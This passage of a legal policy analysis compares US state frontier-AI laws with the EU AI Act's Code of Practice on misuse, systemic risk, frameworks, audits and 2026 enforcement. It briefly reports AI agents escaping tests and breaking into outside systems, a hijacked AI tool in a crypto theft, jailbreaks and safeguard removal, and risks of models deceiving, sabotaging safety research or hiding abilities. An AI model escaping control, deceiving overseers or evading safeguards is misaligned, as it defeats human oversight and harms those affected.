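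**Business customers.** The laws do not require a developer to monitor the businesses that build on its model or to impose safety terms on them. If a large developer promises to do either in its framework, it has to keep the promise. These businesses often know more about their users than the developer does, but the laws do not require them to warn the developer about those users.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. The bill also required the original developer to test for risks from copies that others had modified less heavily. The present laws set no such threshold, so the fine-tuning company's position is unclear.

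The present laws also omit the original RAISE Act's rule on distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs. The original act covered a distilled model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. Under the present laws, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. If a distilled model below that threshold carries out an attack, the harm falls outside the definition, even though the model got its abilities from a frontier model.

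A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back and usually cannot see how people use them, so it has to consider misuse before release. A safeguard that downloaders can easily remove does little to reduce the risk, so a serious assessment would test the model without it. SB 53's July draft required plans for monitoring and responding to critical incidents only for models the developer still controlled. The final text drops that limit and requires every framework to address "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but it does not specify how a developer could do this for copies that other people run on their own computers.

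The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a liability bill, would make developers pay for certain injuries that an AI system causes, however careful the developers were. This rule would not apply if the user, or an intermediary that had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the system, intended the harmful conduct or caused it through negligence. Under the transparency laws, by contrast, a user's guilt does not by itself remove the risk from the developer's assessment.

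### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Two events in autumn 2026 show how these clauses apply. Only SB 53 was in force at the time, and its definition does not require the harm to occur in California.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

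The rise as a whole is not a catastrophic risk, because the definition does not add up separate incidents. For the risk of any one attack to qualify, someone would have to show that:

- the attack alone could cause harm above the casualty or damage threshold;
- the model was a frontier model, which a cheap open model may not be;
- the model would carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight;
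- the developer's release or storage of the model would materially contribute to the harm.

Most of these cases would fail because people directed the AI. Developers could also use the agency's point about novelty to argue that a model contributed little to damage a gang could have done without AI. That argument is weaker if the model let a small group sustain an attack that would otherwise have taken a large team.

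Harm that follows illicit resale is still connected to the developer, because the developer made the model available to a third party, even if the reseller broke its contract. After a public warning from a national agency, a developer would also find it hard to argue that such resale was unforeseeable.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). A November report in Futurism on Binance's own investigation said the hackers prepared for months and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

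The loss is more than six times the damage threshold. Cryptocurrency is probably property, and the theft still counts as a single theft despite the months of preparation. The rest of the definition is harder to satisfy.

The tool would have to run on a frontier model for the harm to count. If another company trained that model, any duty under SB 53 would fall on that company, not Binance.

The loss would count only if the developer's deployment of the model contributed materially to it. Even if the other steps needed no AI, as Segal believes, the theft may have depended on the step that used it. Investigators would have to establish whether the hackers could have taken the money, or nearly as much of it, without the tool.

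The months of preparation suggest that people ran the operation, so the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes probably doesn't apply. It might apply if the hijacked tool carried out the decisive part by itself, with neither the hackers nor Binance's staff supervising it. Even then, the tool's conduct might not count as theft, because an employee tricked into handing over company money, whose position is similar, normally lacks the intent to steal. "Cyberattack" fits better because SB 53 doesn't make it depend on a human offender's state of mind, though the statute doesn't define the word.

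The clause on evading control would apply only if a court accepted that a hijacked model has evaded its user. The case for applying it would be much stronger if evidence showed that the tool had escaped Binance's control through its own behavior and the hackers had then taken advantage.

Based on public accounts, the theft probably falls outside the definition, despite its size. A developer assessing its next model still has to consider whether an agent could carry out a similar theft unsupervised. The Binance case makes it hard to dismiss a loss of that size as unforeseeable.

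## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of deaths, no damage figure and no list of crimes. Under point 65 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
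- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the businesses that build on the model to their users.

| Element | Catastrophic risk (the three states) | Systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Significant impact", with no figure |
| Harm to rights or society | Does not count by itself | Counts |
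| Many small harms | Fail the single-incident test | Can count together |
| How the harm happens | Three listed kinds of conduct | Any way |
| Link to advanced AI | A frontier model must be involved | The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities |

The fraud ring with 40,000 victims falls outside the state definition, but in the EU the number of victims makes it easier to show that the risk spreads at scale. Misuse that causes no physical injury can also qualify as a systemic risk through its effect on fundamental rights, which in EU law include privacy and human dignity.

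The requirement about high-impact capabilities is the condition most likely to exclude a misuse. Point 64 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve. If small, free models can one day do what only the best models can do now, a misuse that relies on those abilities may no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though more people could commit it.

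The Act doesn't define "specific". On a strict reading, a risk counts only if weaker models could not create it. On a looser reading, it also counts if the most advanced capabilities make it much worse. Whether a risk counts can also depend on how narrowly a company describes it. Small models can write convincing scam emails, so "AI-written fraud" would probably not count on the strict reading, but fraud by an agent that holds thousands of persuasive phone conversations at once might.

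### What Article 55 requires

The computing threshold largely determines which models carry the extra duties, while the definition of systemic risk determines which dangers their providers must deal with. *Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires a provider to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
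- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers misuse, because it extends to risks from the model's "use", not only the provider's own use. It also goes further than the state laws, which require a large developer to describe its mitigations and keep its promises. Under the EU Act, a provider must reduce the risk regardless of what it has promised, although Article 55 doesn't specify by how much.

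A provider still has these duties if it adds safeguards to its model. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that safeguards can make a systemic risk acceptable, but the model still presents that risk. To avoid having its model classified as one with systemic risk, a provider would have to show that the model poses no such risk even without safeguards.

The Commission is also clearer than the states about companies that retrain someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't estimate the original compute and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the original provider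 usually remains the only one with duties under Article 55.

Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 do not have to comply until August 2, 2027. The Commission treats every version a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so a version released in 2026 under a new name may also have until then.

### How a company identifies its risks

Article 55 leaves the method open, and the Code of Practice supplies one. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. A company that signs it commits to identifying risks before it puts a model on the market, in these steps (Measure 2.1):

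1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, starting from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole (Appendix 1.1).
2. It analyzes the characteristics and sources of each listed risk (Appendices 1.2 and 1.3).
3. It decides on that basis which of them are systemic.
4. It adds four specified systemic risks, whatever the earlier steps produced (Appendix 1.4).

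In the first step, signatories "will draw upon" examples in Appendix 1.1. These include major accidents and threats to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. The appendix also lists illegal, violent or hateful content, explicitly including child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII). A signatory therefore has to consider CSAM and NCII when it compiles its list, but it does not have to conclude that either is a systemic risk of its model.

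The filter in Appendix 1.2 has three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). It adds six contributing characteristics, such as whether the harm grows with the model's reach, happens quickly, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate damage. The Code doesn't state how many of the six a risk should have or how to weigh them.

The four specified risks skip this filter:

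- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

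Signatories have the most discretion in deciding which listed risks are systemic. Two companies with similar models could both list economic harm from fraud, and one could treat it as systemic while the other dropped it on the grounds that weaker models can also cause it. The Code sets no numerical test for deciding which company is right.

The process has some checks. Signatories must take into account what they learn from monitoring their released models, from serious incidents and near misses, and from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. They must also interpret the Code's appendices in good faith. Before release, they normally have to send the AI Office a Model Report that describes how they identified risks of the five types and justifies the systemic risks they found. The Code does not expressly require them to give a reason for each risk they dropped,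 although the AI Office could ask for one.

### What follows once a risk is on the list

For each risk it identifies, a signatory must develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, gather outside information, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It must keep monitoring the risk after release. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it cannot find any or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

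The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined measurable levels of risk in advance, based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. For risks other than the four specified, it can use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. It must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that users might get around.

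If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. Measure 4.2 lists withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model among the possible steps. The state laws require this only of a large developer whose own framework promises it.

The company still sets the level of risk it will accept. CSET (2025), a Georgetown research center, argues that requiring companies to define their criteria beforehand offers some protection, because a company can't simply relax them when a release date approaches. But a signatory can update its framework if it records what it changed and why, so it can still make a late change as long as the AI Office can see it.

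If a signatory leaves a risk off its list, the Code does not require it to develop scenarios for that risk, test for it or decide whether it is acceptable. Other laws may still apply to the harm.

### How the Code deals with misuse

The Code has no separate category for misuse. It treats misuse as one of the ways in which a systemic risk can arise, and it names several features of a model and its market that make misuse more likely or more harmful (Appendix 1.3.3):

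- the number of business customers and end users;
- how the company releases and distributes the model;
- how easily an attacker can remove its guardrails;
- the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" who might misuse it.

These features matter for every risk on the list. A model with modest abilities and 500 million users may give more people the chance to cause harm than a stronger one that only a few vetted laboratories can use.

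Two of the specified risks, CBRN and cyber, explicitly include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. The cyber entry is therefore much broader than the state laws' clause on unsupervised attacks. Under the EU rules, a provider must assess the use of its model even by a hacker who approves every step, if that use could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

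In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks and said they were not novel. That point matters less under the Code, because its cyber entry names "attack scaling" as one of the ways a model can contribute. A provider could still argue that many of the attacks were too small or too simple to count.

The entry on harmful manipulation might even cover the fraud ring. Its definition includes deception and personalized targeting, and 40,000 victims could count as a "large population". But its example of the damage is harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights, so a provider could argue that the entry concerns political or social influence, not theft.

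Testing has to reflect what a real misuser could do. Evaluators can get very different results from the same model depending on whether they only type questions into the finished chatbot or also retrain it, give it tools and let it run for longer. The Code calls these methods "elicitation" and requires signatories to at least match the misusers' elicitation abilities in each scenario (Appendix 3.2). If the scenario involves a skilled criminal group that would remove the model's refusals, a test that stops at the first refusal is inadequate. The evaluation team must also have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

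Signatories then have to test the safeguards, including against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning meant to remove them. The safeguards must suit the way the company distributes the model. This standard is hard to meet for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can retrain them. One of the Code's examples of a mitigation is withholding the weights at first.

The Code suggests that, after releasing a model, companies collect information about breaches of their usage rules and watch public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. These are examples, so signatories can choose other methods.

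Thieves could also steal a model's weights and misuse the model. Signatories must protect unreleased weights against at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The security commitment does not apply if a freely downloadable model is already more capable, since a thief would gain little.

### The dispute over the list

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups responsible for the safety chapter. Their third draft, from March 2025, drew a protest over how it treated fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

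In CDT's open letter *Civil society’s urgent warning*, groups including the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation objected that the draft had made these risks optional. They said the draft moved them to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", which would let companies select risks. The signers wanted an investigation to discover the risks instead. They also warned that outside evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had chosen, and that businesses building on the model might get no information about the rest.

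The letter answers three arguments for the draft, including that compliance would be easier if the Code resembled the safety frameworks companies already used. The signers replied that all but one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content.

Another argument was that harm to rights arises mostly in finished products, so the businesses that make them should deal with it. The signers replied that the Act requires model providers to assess every systemic risk throughout the model's life, even where someone else also has a duty, and that how a company trains and fine-tunes a model affects these risks. This reply is strong when a model can produce abusive images in any app that uses it, but weaker when the harm depends on one app's design, as with a biased hiring tool.

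The last argument was that systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities. The chairs and vice-chairs defended a similar position in a statement released with the final text of the chapter. They urged the Commission to interpret the duties as "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had drafted the chapter assuming it would bind 5 to 15 providers, and they feared that the 10^25 threshold would soon capture hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier.

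The signers called this reading flawed. They pointed out that Article 51 lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk because its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. They also cited a letter in which lawmakers who had negotiated the Act said the risks need not be narrowed further by severity.

The drafters have the stronger textual argument. Article 3(65) requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the signers quote the definition only from after those words. Article 51 determines which models carry the duties, not which risks their providers must assess. The signers also relied on the International AI Safety Report, which lists NCII and CSAM among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI. That is good evidence that the harm is real, but it doesn't show that the harm requires a frontier model. The harm was already established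 in early 2025, which suggests that weaker models were enough.

The critics have a stronger argument about the purpose of the definition. It names fundamental rights alongside public security, and it covers "actual" as well as foreseeable effects. Those words would have very little effect if the definition excluded every harm that an older model could cause. The looser reading of "specific", which counts a risk if advanced capabilities make it much worse, gives effect to both parts of the sentence.

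The critics got part of what they wanted in the final text. Every signatory must now start from five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on examples that include CSAM and NCII. But the mandatory list still has only four entries, and the condition the drafters defended is the first essential characteristic in the filter. A company must therefore consider these harms at the outset, but it can still argue that they are not systemic.

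### Who signed, and what binds the others

CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code, while Meta had announced that it would not sign. The four supporters then signed, as did Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on documentation and copyright. By signing that chapter, it accepted the procedure for identifying systemic risks, which matters for its chatbot Grok.

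Article 55 still applies to Meta. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a recognized European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate. Such a provider does not have to work through the Code's appendices or treat the four specified risks as given, but it would have trouble explaining why it had not assessed those risks. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigor the Commission will want from companies that comply another way.

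*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET says that signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company following the Code complies with the Act, but Article 55 grants that presumption only for harmonized European standards. A signatory that wrongly dropped a systemic risk from its list could therefore still face a fine under the Act.

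The list could also change. The Commission plans to consider formally updating the Code at least every two years, and it can issue guidance on the Act at any time. Guidance on the meaning of "specific to high-impact capabilities" would affect every provider, including those that did not sign the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining them. It sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models and asked those whose models carry systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, also reports that the office opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on the models.

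The most prominent cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

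In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that both companies had received information requests. She said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Monitoring use is relevant to misuse as well as to escaped agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' changes to their risk assessments.

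The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in early December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defense because the Act exempts some research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt whether the Act extends to incidents during testing. However, Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development. The Commission also considers that internal use can amount to putting a model on the market, for example if it affects the rights of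 people in the EU. A provider could not rely on the exclusion for research before release if a member of the public misused a released model, because that model would already be on the market.

The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings against either company, so these cases have produced no ruling on how freely a provider may decide that a risk is not systemic. Checking such decisions takes expert staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 people for the office's AI safety unit. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

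## What developers must publish about misuse, and what they have published

The state laws require developers to publish two documents that relate to misuse. The frontier AI framework has to cover only catastrophic risk. The transparency report has to list a model's intended uses and the restrictions on its use, whatever harm those restrictions are meant to prevent.

### What a framework must contain

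AGORA's text of SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company can therefore leave ordinary fraud, harassment and sexual images out of its framework. It must describe its approach to ten subjects, about half of which directly concern misuse by users.

| Subject | Bearing on misuse by users |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Direct: they mark the point at which a model could help build a weapon or carry out an attack alone |
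| Mitigations | Direct: these can include refusals, monitoring and limits on access |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Direct: this is the last check before outsiders get the model |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Direct: outsiders may find ways around the safeguards |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Direct, once people are using the model |
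| Security of unreleased weights | Concerns thieves, who could misuse a stolen model |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report | Indirect: a modification can make a model more useful to criminals |
| National, international and industry standards | Indirect |
| Internal governance | Indirect |
| Risks from the company's internal use | Little: the main concern is a model that gets around oversight |

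New York requires developers to cover the same ten subjects, but under the New York State Senate's text, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. California and Illinois only require a developer to describe how it "approaches" them. A promise to consult experts where appropriate might satisfy California's law, but it would be hard to call detailed. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

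None of the three laws requires a developer to hire outside evaluators for its models. The developer only has to describe its approach to using them, which can be noncommittal. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It could release a model without such input and without contradicting this statement, although its transparency report would have to disclose how far third parties were involved.

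### What a transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven facts about a new or substantially modified model: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use.

The last two items have no link to catastrophic risk. If the developer of a frontier model that makes images forbids sexual images of real people, its report must list that rule. The report must also list any rules against fraud or harassment. But the laws do not require a developer to have any such rules, and a company with no restrictions could comply by saying so in its report.

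The report also doesn't have to explain how the developer enforces its rules, how often users break them, or how well its safeguards work against ordinary misuse. It can probably leave out special terms for one customer, such as a security firm allowed to write attack code, because those terms aren't "generally applicable". Only a new or substantially modified model triggers the duty to publish, so a company that loosens its rules six months after release does not have to publish a new report for that reason alone.

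Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments that cover the results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Illinois law calls for these summaries to be machine-readable. A developer can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model.

These documents are public, unlike the Model Reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office. Developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Redaction makes sense for some misuse tests, since a full account of how testers got past a model's biology safeguards would help others try the same thing. However, it also makes it harder for outsiders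 to judge the safeguards.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI (2026) published its current framework on May 28, 2026. OpenAI uses the same document for California and the EU, and it covers the four systemic risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Because of this shared design, OpenAI's California framework covers more misuse than California requires. Its cyber category, like the Code's, includes attacks in which a human hacker directs every step. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference and is not on the state's list.

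OpenAI's framework sorts cyber and CBRN capabilities into three tiers each. A model reaches the second cyber tier if, for example, it can automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI focuses its safeguards on biological and chemical threats because, it says, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings.

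OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. But its framework does not assign particular safeguards to each tier, and words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" give the company wide discretion. The framework has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

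Some misuse that the state definition covers does not fit neatly into this scheme. OpenAI places unsupervised theft and extortion under loss of control, where the tiers measure autonomy, deception and unauthorized action. But these crimes can happen without any loss of control, as when a criminal orders an agent to empty bank accounts and leaves it to work unsupervised.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said it covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the list on Anthropic's transparency hub, which describes its safety practices, also included harmful manipulation.

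The hub lists child safety, election integrity and discrimination among the "other domains" that Anthropic studies outside these categories. It mentions fraud and incitement to violence as risks under the company's Usage Policy, the rules for customers. Anthropic's model, Claude, produces text and speech, so the company has less reason than the maker of an image generator to plan for fake nude photographs. But text can still sexualize a real person or a child.

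| Type of misuse | State definition of catastrophic risk | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's description of its framework and other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level help | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Only with no meaningful human oversight | Tracked if large-scale and sophisticated, including attacks people direct | Tracked |
| Theft or extortion by an unsupervised agent | Covered | Tracked under loss of control | Not listed separately |
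| Influence operations | Not listed | Tracked under harmful manipulation, without tiers | Harmful manipulation tracked |
| Fraud that people direct | Not covered | Not listed | Usage Policy |
| CSAM | Not covered | Not mentioned | Child safety is among the "other domains" |
| NCII | Not covered | Not mentioned | Not listed |

The voluntary frameworks that Google, Meta and xAI published in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, had similar or narrower lists of risks. Meta's February framework covered cyber offence and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August framework grouped risks into malicious use, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. Google's September framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. None of the three companies made non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse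 material a tracked risk category.

### Whether the state can enforce a promise about ordinary misuse

A company can promise more than the law requires. If a large developer promises to block sexual images of real people and then lets users make them, the attorney general might try to act against it under the duty to "implement" and "comply with" the framework, or under the ban on false and misleading statements.

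The duty to comply doesn't cover a promise that appears only in a usage policy, because a usage policy is not a framework. If the promise is in the framework, the attorney general could argue that the company must comply with the whole published document. The company would reply that the statute defines a framework as protocols for "catastrophic risks", so a promise about sexual images isn't legally part of it, even if it is in the same file. The company probably has the better argument, since courts normally apply a statute's own definitions. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally helps the attorney general's argument only a little.

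OpenAI's promises about influence operations are an example of this problem. The company says that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework", which suggests that all of the document is binding. But it also describes the document as covering catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA" (another name for SB 53), which suggests that only the parts about those risks are binding.

The two rules against false statements have similar limits. The first bars any frontier developer from misleading people about "catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. The second bars a large developer from misleading people about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". The first rule does not cover a false claim that a filter stops sexual images, and the second covers it only if the filter is part of the framework. A broken promise is not always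 a false statement, because the company may have meant it at the time. The rules also exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The transparency report offers a third route. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish "a compliant document", and a report that lists a ban missing from the company's terms would arguably not comply. But if the terms do ban sexual images, the report is accurate even if the company never enforces the ban. Consumer-protection law may be more useful against a company that exaggerates its safeguards, and SB 53 leaves such laws in place.

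The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements made outside the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate safety policy alongside their legal framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy", and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that exceed legal requirements. Breaking a promise in one of these policies does not by itself breach the duty to comply with the framework, but a developer that falsely claims to have applied the policy's safeguards against bioweapons could still violate the law, wherever it makes the claim.

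OpenAI has not completely separated its legal framework from its Preparedness Framework. The legal framework states that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on deployment. A prosecutor could argue that those details are part of the legal framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) describes the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

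The dispute concerned OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

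OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests.

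The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

Nolan reports no ruling or penalty. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

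If the wording was ambiguous, as OpenAI concedes, the company has a better argument that its claim of compliance was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 has an exception for false statements that meet that standard, but none for failing to comply with a framework, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required. The statute also doesn't require courts to interpret unclear promises against the company that wrote them, although such a rule would encourage precise drafting.

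The complaint was about safeguards against a misbehaving model, but the same problem could arise with misuse by users. A company could say that its safeguards against hackers apply only when a second condition is met, and outsiders may have no way to test that condition.

### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois's yearly audits of large developers begin on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the requirement applies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a step from disclosure to independent verification.

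Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, an independent auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and must have access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

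The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which sets out the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and internal-use assessments. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

For misuse, the most valuable part of an audit is checking whether the developer keeps its commitments. If a developer commits in its framework to testing a model's biology safeguards against jailbreaks before each release, the auditor can look for the test records. The auditor should also check that transparency reports list the model's restrictions on use, including those unrelated to catastrophic risk.

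The auditor examines the company's compliance, and the act does not require anyone to test the model itself or judge how strict the framework is. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could mislead readers.

The audit doesn't have to cover Section 15, which contains the duty to report critical safety incidents. An auditor would still have to check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but the act doesn't require a separate search for incidents the developer failed to report.

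### Weak standards and later changes

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor. He said a company must adopt a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it, but can choose what the plan says and change it as needed.

The statute largely supports his claim. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, but it can change the framework at any time without the state's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not specify whether the old version remains binding until then. A developer could argue that a change takes effect once adopted, which would let it release a model under a weaker rule a few weeks before the public learns of the rule. The attorney general could answer that the developer must comply with the framework it has published.

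Companies also have competitive reasons to weaken their plans. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Companies can change their frameworks under SB 53, and the law's supporters do not deny this. Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. It also wants standards flexible enough to change as best practices emerge. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic stressed that companies would be publicly accountable for their commitments and face financial penalties for breaking them.

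The requirement to justify changes addresses the worry about hidden changes well. A company may hesitate to weaken a rule if it has to explain why in public, and legislators can use the explanation when they decide whether to set a rule of their own. The requirement does less about low initial standards, because a company that promised little at the start has few commitments to weaken. It also applies only to the framework that the law requires. Anthropic revised its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and SB 53 did not require it to publish a justification.

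Some important changes would also be easy to overlook. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. If it moved that baseline to 2026, when many people already had powerful chatbots, the same model would appear to add much less danger. OpenAI would have to publish and justify the change if it was material, but outsiders would need enough expertise to see why the year mattered.

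## Which incidents must be reported

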